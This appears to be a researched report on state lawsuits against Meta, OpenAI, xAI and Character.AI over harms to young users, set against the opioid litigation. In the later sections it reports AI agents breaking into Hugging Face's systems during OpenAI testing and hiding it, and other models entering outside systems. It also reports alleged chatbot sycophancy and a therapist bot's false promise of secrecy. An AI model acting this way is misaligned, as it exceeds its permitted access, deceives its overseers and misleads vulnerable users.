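The attorneys general began investigating social media companies in 2021, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's *Attorney General Neronha, coalition announce largest Big Tech settlement in history*. Most of the states sued Meta in October 2023, accusing it of designing its platforms to addict children and hiding the risks. They also alleged that Meta had received millions of complaints about underage users on Instagram and made no serious effort to close the accounts, according to McCauley's *Maine to receive $56 million in landmark Meta settlement over addictive features* (2026). Meta replied that it had introduced more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their families, according to Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023).

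Meta lost two jury trials in March 2026, before the main federal case went to trial. One was the Los Angeles case that a young woman won against Meta and YouTube. The other was brought by New Mexico, which had sued on its own in December 2023 under its Unfair Practices Act and for public nuisance, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice.

The New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations of the act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, totaling $375 million, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. Connecticut's maximum is also $5,000 per violation.

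Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the public nuisance claim without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance because they contributed to a mental health crisis among teenagers and facilitated child sexual exploitation. He called them "a significant contributing cause to the crisis," according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. Biedscheid compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution, which avoids the objection that a product harms only the people who choose to use it.

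The New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, including $420 million for treatment. Meta must also limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month (about three hours a day), show warnings and restrict its AI chatbots, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The order lasts five years, The Jerusalem Post reported.

Biedscheid rejected many of the state's other requests. According to IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*, the law limits such orders to current harms and "highly probable risks of harm." A state suing an AI company over a danger that has not yet caused much damage might have trouble meeting that test.

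Meta said it would appeal. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Source NM that the appeal could take "months, if not years." The order also set no deadline for the new safeguards, so New Mexico could wait a long time for them and for the money.

### The Oakland trial

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers presided over the federal case in Oakland, California. In June 2026 she rejected Meta's attempt to dispose of the states' claims before trial, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first, in a bellwether trial that began in mid-August. They accused Meta of breaking their consumer protection laws by misrepresenting the risks to teenagers. About two dozen other states joined them on a federal claim that Meta had collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, the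 Daily Journal reported.

Arturo Béjar, who used to work on child safety at Meta, testified that the company's own studies had found much more harm to young users than it admitted in public. Purdue's own records had hurt it in the same way. The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break," a feature that prompted children to close the app. They accused him of promoting it publicly even though very few teenagers used it, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026).

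Meta settled on 26 August, before Mosseri finished testifying. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify later. The two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), so the trial probably helped close a deal already taking shape.

The New Mexico judgment gave Meta another reason to settle. Its two parts total $942 million, or roughly $440 per resident. If every state and territory in the settlement had won as much per person, Meta would have owed more than $120 billion.

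The states also had a lot to lose. Meta could have appealed to the Supreme Court, which has never ruled on whether states can get around Section 230 by suing over a platform's design. Matthew Lawrence, the law professor who criticised the settlement, told Hendrix that the possibility of such an appeal was present throughout the case and that the settlement "could very well be the best you could get."

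Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement the same day that Tong and several other attorneys general announced it as subject to court approval, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). Some later commentary still treated it as pending. Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas* reported that she found it "fair, reasonable, and equitable," although that morning she had voiced concern about ways around the new parental controls.

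### What Meta agreed to

The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It is a consent judgment, a court order whose terms the parties agreed to, so a judge can enforce it. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

Some terms depend on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat accept comparable ones. The table draws on *Attorney General Tong Announces $17.1 Billion Settlement with Meta* (Connecticut Attorney General, 2026) and *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

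| Subject | What Meta has to do now | If all three rivals accept comparable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to the states | $12.19 billion over ten years | Up to $17.1 billion |
| Daily limit for minors | Two hours on Instagram and Facebook combined, for five years | One hour on each platform, for ten years |
| Night-time use by minors | Block access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Stricter limits |

The stricter daily limit would matter most to teenagers who use only Instagram. A teenager who split their time evenly between the two platforms could still spend two hours a day on them.

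Meta must also interrupt minors with a pause after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use. It may not send them push notifications during school hours. It must hide the number of likes on posts from teenagers by default and stop offering them filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Within a year, it must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a set level of accuracy. Most of these duties last ten years, according to JURIST, so the five-year period in some accounts applies only to the time limits.

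An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. Meta chooses the auditor together with a committee of up to six attorney general offices, and the auditor can see raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

New Mexico, Texas and Florida did not join the settlement. New Mexico had its own judgment, and Texas negotiated a separate deal worth more than $1 billion. Reports that give a total of $18 billion seem to have added the Texas deal. That deal may also explain why Meta puts the conditional money at $5.3 billion, while the difference between the states' two totals is $4.9 billion.

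### How much money it is

Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion. The guaranteed payments come to $12.19 billion ÷ 10, or about $1.22 billion a year.

| | Guaranteed | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment per year | $1.22 billion | $1.71 billion |
| Share of Meta's 2025 revenue | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Days of revenue needed to pay it | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Meta may recover some of the settlement money through its taxes. Companies generally cannot deduct what they pay a government for breaking the law, but they can deduct restitution and the cost of repairing harm. The states have to classify at least half of the money as restitution or repair, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. At the federal rate of 21%, the deduction could save Meta about $1.3 billion on the guaranteed payments.

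The most Meta could pay under the settlement is a bit less than a third of the $58 billion that the opioid settlements are worth. However, that $58 billion is spread across dozens of companies, none of which agreed to pay as much as Meta. The settlement is still a lighter burden for Meta than the opioid litigation was for Purdue, which no longer exists. Meta can pay each year's instalment out of less than a week's revenue.

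The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) described the Meta settlement as the largest state consumer protection settlement with one company outside the tobacco settlements of the 1990s. Tong overstated its size when he called it "the largest settlement in American history with a single defendant," since BP agreed to pay more than $20 billion to the federal government and five states over its 2010 oil spill.

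Connecticut will receive up to $265.4 million, somewhat less than half of what it expects from all its opioid settlements. Tong's office announced only the maximum. If the guaranteed proportion is the same as it is nationally, the state is guaranteed roughly $190 million. Connecticut has only about 1.1% of the US population but gets about 1.6% of the total, partly because Florida and Texas, two of the largest states, are not taking a share.

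Connecticut may also have received extra for leading an older investigation into how Meta had shared Facebook users' information with outside firms such as Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The settlement resolved that investigation too. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay that state $25 billion for lying about its privacy practices, including after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. That award, for privacy alone, is more than 47 states obtained for all their claims. For now, the other states seem to have settled their privacy claims for too little, though a higher court could easily cut such a large award.

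"Meta strip-mined the souls of America's children for maximum profit," Tong said when he announced the settlement. He also said that the case "has never been about money" and told TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, "You're next." He did not mention AI companies.

### The criticisms and how well they hold up

The most serious complaint is that the settlement lets Meta keep recommending posts the way it does now. Its algorithm, which selects whatever is likely to keep a person on the app, remains the default for teenagers. Meta only has to offer a chronological feed and remind teenagers every 90 days that they can choose it. Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, who had pointed out how few people change their settings, told Hendrix that the settlement limits how long teenagers are exposed, "but when you get there, you're going to be exposed to it all." Meta has four months to introduce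 the chronological feed, which it has offered in Europe for two years.

The states could reply that a limit on time does not depend on what anyone posts, so it is easier to defend under the First Amendment than a rule about which posts to recommend. Connecticut's new law will also fill part of this gap by requiring parental consent for minors' personalised feeds. Its default ban on notifications runs from 9 p.m. to 8 a.m., five hours longer than Meta's six-hour block.

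#### Audits and spending

Outsiders will see little of what the auditor finds. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents could not judge for themselves how safe a platform is. The public will get summaries, according to JURIST, but these are much less useful than data to researchers checking the auditor's conclusions.

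What the auditor measures may matter more than who reads the results. Lawrence thought the auditor would check whether Meta had introduced the time limits and age checks, but not whether fewer teenagers used the apps compulsively. Tong's office said the auditor would also assess how well the changes work. Cooper thought the text allowed this but didn't require it, and that much would depend on the work plan the auditor and the committee were to draw up in the first 90 days. If the plan doesn't include measuring harm, Meta could comply fully for ten years without anyone learning whether teenagers were better off.

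Lawrence also doubted that the offices of six attorneys general had enough staff to supervise a company of Meta's size. He would have preferred a well-funded agency with a hundred people.

The Meta settlement has looser spending rules than the opioid settlements, since it only suggests uses for the money, such as crisis lines. Tong's office said at least half of the money would go to repairing harm to young people. That may just be the share that the states have to report for tax purposes, and legislatures could still spend the rest on anything they wanted.

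#### Privacy

To apply different rules to minors, a platform must find out which users are minors. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, from the free-market think tank AEI, lists the risk to privacy and anonymity among the main criticisms. An adult whom Meta mistook for a 16-year-old might have to provide an identity document to regain access. The accuracy thresholds should limit such mistakes, but stricter checks usually mean collecting more information. EPIC was instead concerned that the settlement does not address the "abusive underlying data practices" that the group blames for much of the harm.

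#### Meta's rivals

Lawrence called the settlement a Trojan horse, partly because he thought it might burden new companies that wanted to build healthier social media. This seems overstated, because the settlement cannot bind a company that did not sign it, and it takes account of a newcomer only once the newcomer has 5 million teenage users who spend at least half an hour a day on the app for four months. If such a company refused comparable terms, Meta could go back to the looser ones. The states would then lose some of the conditional money, which gives them a financial reason to pursue any large app that refuses.

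Meta published an open letter asking TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, even though their agreement would help trigger about $5 billion in extra payments by Meta. C.J. Mahoney, its chief legal officer, told States Newsroom that teenagers move between dozens of apps, so the limits would work only if the whole industry adopted them. Meta may think that losing teenagers to TikTok would cost it more than $5 billion, or it may not expect its rivals to agree.

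Cooper also doubted that all three would volunteer. But they do not have to, because a law imposing equivalent duties would count too. She thought a single state's law might be enough, which would give legislators an unusual incentive to pass one.

According to AEI, some critics object to the whole method, calling the settlement "regulatory capture via litigation" and complaining that it contains rules a legislature could not constitutionally have passed. Meetali Jain, the lawyer for families suing AI companies, counted this in the settlement's favour. People who think legislatures should make such rules will find this settlement harder to accept than the opioid ones, because it sets rules for how tens of millions of young people may use a means of communication.

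### What carries over to AI companies

The August settlement does not cover AI chatbots, not even Meta's own. The New Mexico order includes safeguards for chatbots, but Meta's appeal could overturn them. No court has to follow the settlement in a case against OpenAI, because Meta settled without a verdict and, under its terms, the agreement sets no legal standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions.

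The Meta cases are still good evidence that general consumer protection laws can work against software. New Mexico persuaded a jury under a statute much like Connecticut's, and the four states in Oakland got their claims to trial. They relied heavily on Meta's own research, which took years to obtain. The states have only recently begun to collect comparable documents from AI companies, and may not find any as damaging.

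New Mexico also persuaded a judge that software had helped cause a statewide crisis. That may encourage an attorney general who wants to bring a nuisance claim over chatbots, but researchers have studied teenagers' use of social media for much longer than their use of chatbots.

The age checks are probably the easiest of Meta's terms to apply to a chatbot. If Meta can make them work, OpenAI or Google probably can too. The time limits would suit chatbots less well. Two hours a day may be a sensible limit for Instagram, but a student might need a chatbot for longer to finish an assignment, and someone in a crisis could get a dangerous answer in the first five minutes.

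A state worried about sycophancy would want to change what the chatbot writes, and the Meta settlement offers little guidance on that. Lawrence noticed that in the parts closest to regulating content, Meta mostly says it already protects teenagers and promises to continue. The states obtained their firmest terms on matters unrelated to what a post says.

All of Meta's new duties concern minors, but several of the worst allegations against chatbots involve adults such as Stein-Erik Soelberg. Jain told Hendrix that politicians of both parties generally agree about protecting children, and that she had brought cases for adults with AI-related delusions partly to extend that sympathy to them. A multistate coalition might be much harder to keep together if it sought limits on what adults can do.

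Jennifer King, who studies privacy and data policy at Stanford University, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not have "5-7 years to drag out their kid/teen strategy." Jain suspected that Google and OpenAI had promoted products for students and teenagers that summer partly because of what was happening in court. The states can also move faster against AI companies than they did against Meta, since they can reuse their legal arguments and many of the same lawyers. Eight of them sued OpenAI less than two months after the settlement. But the Meta case took almost three years to go from the first lawsuits to a settlement, which left the main questions about Section 230 and the First Amendment open. An AI company with enough money could litigate those questions all the way to the Supreme Court.

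## The state lawsuits against AI companies so far

By early December 2026 at least ten states had sued OpenAI, eight of them on the same day. States had brought far fewer cases against other AI companies. No judge appears to have ruled on the states' claims against OpenAI, so the complaints are still only allegations.

| Date (2026) | Who acted | Company | Action | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
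| January | California, Arizona | xAI | Separate investigations | No lawsuit announced |
| January and May | Kentucky, Pennsylvania | Character.AI | Separate lawsuits | Company bankrupt since October |
| June | Florida | OpenAI | Lawsuit | Pending |
| June | 42 attorneys general, led by New York | OpenAI | Joint investigation | No result announced |
| August | 15 states, led by Iowa | OpenAI | Joint investigation of the Hugging Face attack | No result announced |
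| October | Eight states | OpenAI | Separate but coordinated lawsuits | Pending |
| November | California | OpenAI | Lawsuit | Pending |

### xAI and Character.AI

In January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI because people were using its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexual images. Days later he ordered the company to stop making such images and helping others make them. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites the state's criminal law on child sexual abuse material, its civil law on sexual deepfakes and its law against unfair business practices. Bonta gave xAI five days to report what it was doing about the problem.

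Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, opened a similar investigation, according to State AG Report's *AGs Step Up AI Accountability*. Neither state appears to have sued xAI.

These cases should be easier to prove than a case about sycophancy. A sexual image of a real child is illegal whatever the user does next, so a state does not have to show that the chatbot changed anyone's behaviour. Bonta's office also pointed out that xAI had marketed Grok on its "spicy mode," which produces explicit content.

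Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, accusing it of endangering children. Pennsylvania's Department of State, which licenses doctors and other professionals, sued the company around the start of May. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, links to the Pennsylvania complaint but mistakenly lists it among the suits against OpenAI.

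Character.AI's bankruptcy does not necessarily end these two cases. Bankruptcy law generally lets a state keep enforcing its consumer protection laws, although the judge in Purdue's bankruptcy paused the states' suits. Even if Kentucky and Pennsylvania won penalties, they would have to compete with Character.AI's other creditors for the money.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. It filed in largely rural Highlands County and named five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The complaint's first numbered paragraph is just "Not so," with a footnote to OpenAI's web page on parental controls (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026).

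*Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* lists the ten counts in Florida's complaint. Four are under the state's consumer protection law. The others are negligence, gross negligence, two product liability claims (for the design and for the lack of warnings), fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida brought nearly every kind of claim that governments had tried against opioid companies, including several that require proof of how ChatGPT affected people.

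One of the consumer protection counts accuses OpenAI of breaking the federal law on children's online privacy. Florida treats the violation as an unfair practice under state law and says explicitly that it is not enforcing the federal law directly. A state that enforces the federal law has to sue in federal court, so this wording probably helps Florida keep the case in state court in Highlands County.

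Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, damages, and the profits OpenAI made from the alleged conduct, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from describing ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without parental consent, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Keller Postman, a private firm specialising in mass claims, is working on the case with the attorney general's staff.

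State prosecutors were already conducting a separate criminal investigation. They opened it after reading conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office.

OpenAI responded to Florida's suit by pointing to its safety work. A spokesperson acknowledged that this work would not bring back a child who had died, but said "we're committed to getting this right," Law360 reported in *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*.

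In September Florida asked the court to halt the development of ChatGPT while the case continues. Judges usually grant such an order only if the plaintiff is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. A halt could cost OpenAI far more than the penalties and would come before a jury had heard any evidence. The court had not announced a ruling by early December.

### The eight suits of 14 October

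The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix found that the suits have the same outside counsel and contain long identical passages. Matthew Bergman, whose law centre represents families suing AI companies, called the suits "the most significant coordinated state action ever taken" against an AI company.

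The states could have filed one joint suit in federal court, as 33 states did against Meta. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that they filed separately to try the cases before local juries. Their choice of courts fits this explanation. Arkansas, Nebraska and West Virginia filed outside their capitals' counties, as Florida had done. West Virginia chose Mason County, which has about 25,000 people.

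Separate suits also make it harder for OpenAI to get the cases before one judge. The federal panel that combined the local governments' opioid suits has no power over cases in state court, and a company usually cannot move a state's consumer protection suit to federal court just because the company is based elsewhere. OpenAI may have to defend the same conduct in eight courts at once, and a loss in any of them would encourage the other states. But it also has eight chances to win an early ruling that the other courts might follow.

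#### Arizona's counts

Arizona relied entirely on its consumer protection law. Its five counts, as Zweifel-Keegan summarises them, are a good guide to the other complaints:

1. **False statements:** OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, its suitability for teenagers, the amount of human oversight and its app store age ratings.
2. **Omissions:** OpenAI hid its use of sycophancy and human-like behaviour to make users dependent.
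3. **Unfair design:** OpenAI released a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks.
4. **Unlicensed advice:** ChatGPT gives medical, legal and accounting advice that nobody has verified and that is often wrong.
5. **Unsafe testing:** OpenAI failed to secure the environments in which it tests AI agents, and hid the resulting attacks from consumers.

The first count is probably the easiest to prove, especially on the age ratings, which are specific claims that parents rely on.

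The second and third counts depend more on what OpenAI intended and how ChatGPT affects people, and the evidence of dependence is still weak. Arizona also makes a more concrete allegation to support them: ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends the same things, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Chat logs could show whether this happened, but the state would need many of them to show that it was common.

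The fourth count could affect far more of ChatGPT's ordinary uses than the other counts. Many people ask it about a rash or a tax form, and some have no affordable alternative. A court could require clearer warnings without stopping these answers, but a broad ruling that ChatGPT practises medicine without a licence might lead OpenAI to withdraw a lot of useful help.

#### What the other states add

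Arkansas went furthest beyond consumer protection law. Its complaint adds claims of negligence, public nuisance and defective design, and accuses OpenAI of breaking a state law on children's and teenagers' privacy. The first three claims require proof that ChatGPT caused harm, but Arkansas could still win on deception without that proof.

Arkansas's 73-page complaint names eight OpenAI companies. The state is seeking $10,000 for each violation of its consumer protection law and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a jury found 75,000 violations, as a New Mexico jury did in the case against Meta, the basic penalty could reach $750 million. But the New Mexico jury applied a different state's law, so an Arkansas court might count far fewer violations.

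Montana used its data privacy law, which bars companies from using design features that significantly increase the time a minor spends on a service unless the minor or, for a child, a parent consents. This law could be a better basis for a sycophancy claim than a general ban on unfairness, because Montana would not have to show that the extra time harmed anyone. It would still have to show that flattery kept minors on the service significantly longer.

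Iowa emphasised harm to older residents, for which it can seek higher penalties. The state argues that OpenAI tries to attract older people, for example through events that teach them to use AI. Idaho made the broadest accusation, writing that OpenAI's conduct had caused lost lives, cyberattacks and "now a plausible threat of civilizational collapse." The last part is a prediction about future AI systems, which a consumer protection case is poorly suited to testing.

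#### The requests to halt testing

In the October complaints, the states cite the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that OpenAI's testing is unsafe. They rely on the company's own admissions about the incident, which makes the basic facts hard for OpenAI to dispute. Iowa brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

The states want more than penalties. Arkansas has asked the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work. The state also wants to ban models that can improve themselves until OpenAI shows that they will act in line with human values. Newsroom America attributes a similar request about self-improving models to the states generally.

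A court in Faulkner County, Arkansas, would have trouble granting either. OpenAI does not test its models in Arkansas, so the order would mostly govern conduct in other states. It would also go well beyond the usual remedy for deception, which is to make the company stop making misleading statements. If OpenAI told the public exactly how risky its tests were, the deception would end but the risk would remain. Arkansas's negligence and nuisance claims may be a better basis for such an order, because they concern dangerous conduct as well as misleading statements.

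The proposed ban on self-improving models is also vague. Courts normally require an order clear enough for a company to tell whether it is complying. People disagree about human values, and researchers have no accepted test for whether a model will act on them. A requirement to keep test systems disconnected from the internet would be narrower and much easier to enforce. The request for outside monitors falls between the two in ease of enforcement, because a judge could specify what the monitors had to check.

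#### OpenAI's answer and the evidence so far

Fortune reported that OpenAI promised more safeguards and said it was reviewing "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July attack. The company wants rules for the whole industry, much as Meta did after its settlement.

Newsroom America expects OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that it has added strong protections over the past year. The first two arguments would not help much against Arizona's first count.

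The recent protections could affect what a court orders. All the incidents in the complaints may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. A state can seek penalties for past conduct, but it has less reason to demand changes that a company has already made. The states reply that nobody has shown the current version to be safer. A few days before they sued, Common Sense Media reported that some of the new protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until they did.

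The states' evidence is still fairly thin. Zweifel-Keegan describes a shared and limited set of chat logs and whistleblower accounts. These could be enough to get past an early motion to dismiss, but the states will probably need OpenAI's internal documents to win at trial.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about seven weeks after Bonta served his subpoena. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), he accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, and called it a public nuisance. His allegation that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable gives the nuisance claim a better basis than private conversations would.

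California is also better placed than Arkansas to change how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so an order from a California judge would mainly govern conduct inside the state. Bonta already oversees OpenAI's nonprofit parent under the state's charity law, and he obtained safety commitments when the company restructured in October 2025.

The suit is only a few weeks old, and OpenAI will probably contest the nuisance claim before anyone examines the evidence in detail. If a judge lets the claim proceed, other states may add a nuisance claim to their own suits.

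### How the pattern compares with the opioid suits

Republicans have been much quicker than Democrats to sue OpenAI. Of the ten attorneys general who have sued, eight are Republicans and two, Mayes of Arizona and Bonta of California, are Democrats. Party also mattered in the opioid litigation, but mostly during settlement. The states that appealed the first Purdue plan, including Connecticut, all had Democratic attorneys general.

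The Republican suits make it harder for the Trump administration, which wants to limit state regulation of AI, to present state action as a Democratic project. But the parties agree on more than one would guess from the list of lawsuits. The 42-state investigation is bipartisan and has a Democratic leader, Letitia James of New York. Several Democratic attorneys general may be waiting for OpenAI's documents before they sue.

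West Virginia sued Purdue early, in 2001, and was in the first large group of states to sue OpenAI. The states are also working together much sooner than they did on opioids. Attorneys general opened their main joint investigation of Purdue 20 years after OxyContin launched, but their joint investigation of OpenAI began less than four years after ChatGPT launched. The eight October suits were filed separately, but their shared lawyers and text make them closer to a multistate action than the first opioid suits were.

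#### One main defendant

The opioid suits involved dozens of companies, while nearly all the state suits over AI so far are against OpenAI. This is partly because ChatGPT has, according to the states, almost half of the American chatbot market. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, and most of the best-known lawsuits by families concern OpenAI's products. But other companies make chatbots with similar features, and Google and Meta have confirmed that their models entered other companies' systems during tests.

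A settlement with OpenAI alone would therefore leave much of the industry free to continue as before. The states addressed this problem in the Meta settlement by making some terms depend on Meta's rivals. They could try the same with OpenAI, which already wants rules that cover everyone.

OpenAI is also a less certain source of money than the drug distributors or Meta. It confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June, days before the joint investigation became public (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). A company that wants to sell shares has a reason to settle large lawsuits, because investors dislike uncertainty. But if the claims grow too large, the states could end up bargaining over what OpenAI can afford.

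The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World discusses whether OpenAI might file for bankruptcy. By mid-October, it had counted about 80 lawsuits against OpenAI over injuries and state claims, and another 29 over copyright. The opioid maker Purdue faced about 2,600 lawsuits when it filed for bankruptcy. OpenAI has not yet lost any of the state cases, so the comparison with Purdue is premature, though Character.AI shows that an AI company can fail long before a state wins its case.

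#### Documents and local governments

The eight states sued with much less internal evidence than they had against Purdue in its later years, when the company had already pleaded guilty to a federal crime and turned over millions of pages. The June subpoena to OpenAI may eventually produce similar evidence. Its subjects include advertising and sycophancy, according to a Wall Street Journal passage in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission sent its own demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, each more than 50 pages long, on the same day as the October suits.

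Cities and counties have so far played almost no part in the lawsuits against AI companies. Thousands of them sued over opioids because they were paying for ambulances, treatment and foster care, but few, if any, can identify comparable spending caused by chatbots. Families have partly taken their place. They have brought most of the lawsuits not filed by states, and their lawyers have found many of the chatbot conversations that the states now rely on.

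This should make a settlement simpler, because OpenAI would not need thousands of local governments to give up their claims, though the families could still sue. It also gives the states less leverage than they had over the opioid companies.

### What Connecticut has done since February

Connecticut does not appear to have sued an AI company, and it did not join any of the ten lawsuits against OpenAI. In February Tong's office disclosed that it was investigating an unnamed chatbot company, but it has announced no result.

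On 10 September, Tong and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to hide what they had done (Roman, 2026, *CT leaders demand answers from OpenAI over rogue AI agents*). Two weeks later, Tong joined the letter asking Congress for federal rules.

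Tong's most direct legal action has been against Character.AI. In late November he asked a bankruptcy court not to let the company sell users' conversations with its chatbots, in which they had discussed eating disorders, suicidal thoughts and sexual experiences.

#### The Character.AI auction

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and wanted to sell the business quickly. The sale would include the chat histories of about 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

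Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia intervened in October. In a notice to the court, they described a test in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist told a user, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones (2026) quotes the notice in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* and argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models. Jones reasons that if Character.AI had no right to collect some of the data, it may have no right to sell models trained on it.

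The states and the United States Trustee also wanted the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on whether and how the company could sell users' data. On 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company then published a 48-page sale contract that left out all nine of the states' conditions on user data.

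Smirks and Pangs Acquisition made the first bid for Character.AI's main business, offering $10 million. The company had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it to open the auction. Hong (2026) noted in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

Tong and 41 other attorneys general objected to the deal. They pointed out that Smirks and Pangs would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data when users asked, and that it could resell the conversations. Character.AI had said in its policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Tong said in Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Challenges Plan* that the company was trying to "do exactly what they said they wouldn't do." The states asked the court to reject the deal or at least exclude children's chats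 and other sensitive data.

Shannon let the auction go ahead, but only if Character.AI disclosed who was behind the bid. The company named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. The licence does not include users' chats. Tong had objected to that deal too.

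The states seem to have obtained part of what they wanted. According to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or data associated with them. Character.AI also denies that it is selling information to a data buyer, on the grounds that Smirks and Pangs plans to keep running the service. The company did not say whether the states' objection led to the exclusion, but the terms the states had attacked a week earlier contained no such protection.

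The exclusion may miss many children, because some will have given a false age when they signed up. It also doesn't protect adults who confided in a chatbot. The sale includes the models too, so if Character.AI trained them on minors' conversations, the buyer will still benefit from that data.

Shannon will hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and he could approve the sale, reject it or add conditions.

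#### How it compares with Purdue

Tong objected on Connecticut's behalf in both bankruptcies, arguing that the company was using bankruptcy to escape obligations. He was trying to preserve the state's right to sue the Sackler family in the Purdue case, and he is now trying to preserve users' control of their data in the Character.AI case.

The two winning bids for Character.AI total about $52 million, less than 1% of the $7.4 billion Purdue settlement. Even if the states won large penalties, they could collect very little. Some of Character.AI's value had also left the company before it failed, as happened at Purdue. In 2024 Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology in a deal reportedly worth about $2.7 billion, much of which went to shareholders. That was a commercial deal with an outside company, whereas the Sacklers took money out of a business they owned while it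 faced lawsuits.

Speed is the other big difference. Purdue's bankruptcy took more than six years, which gave Connecticut time to appeal and negotiate. Character.AI expects to complete its sale about 11 weeks after filing. If Shannon approves it, the company plans to hand over the service around 31 December, one day before Connecticut's rules on AI companions take effect. Tong could then enforce those rules against the new owner.
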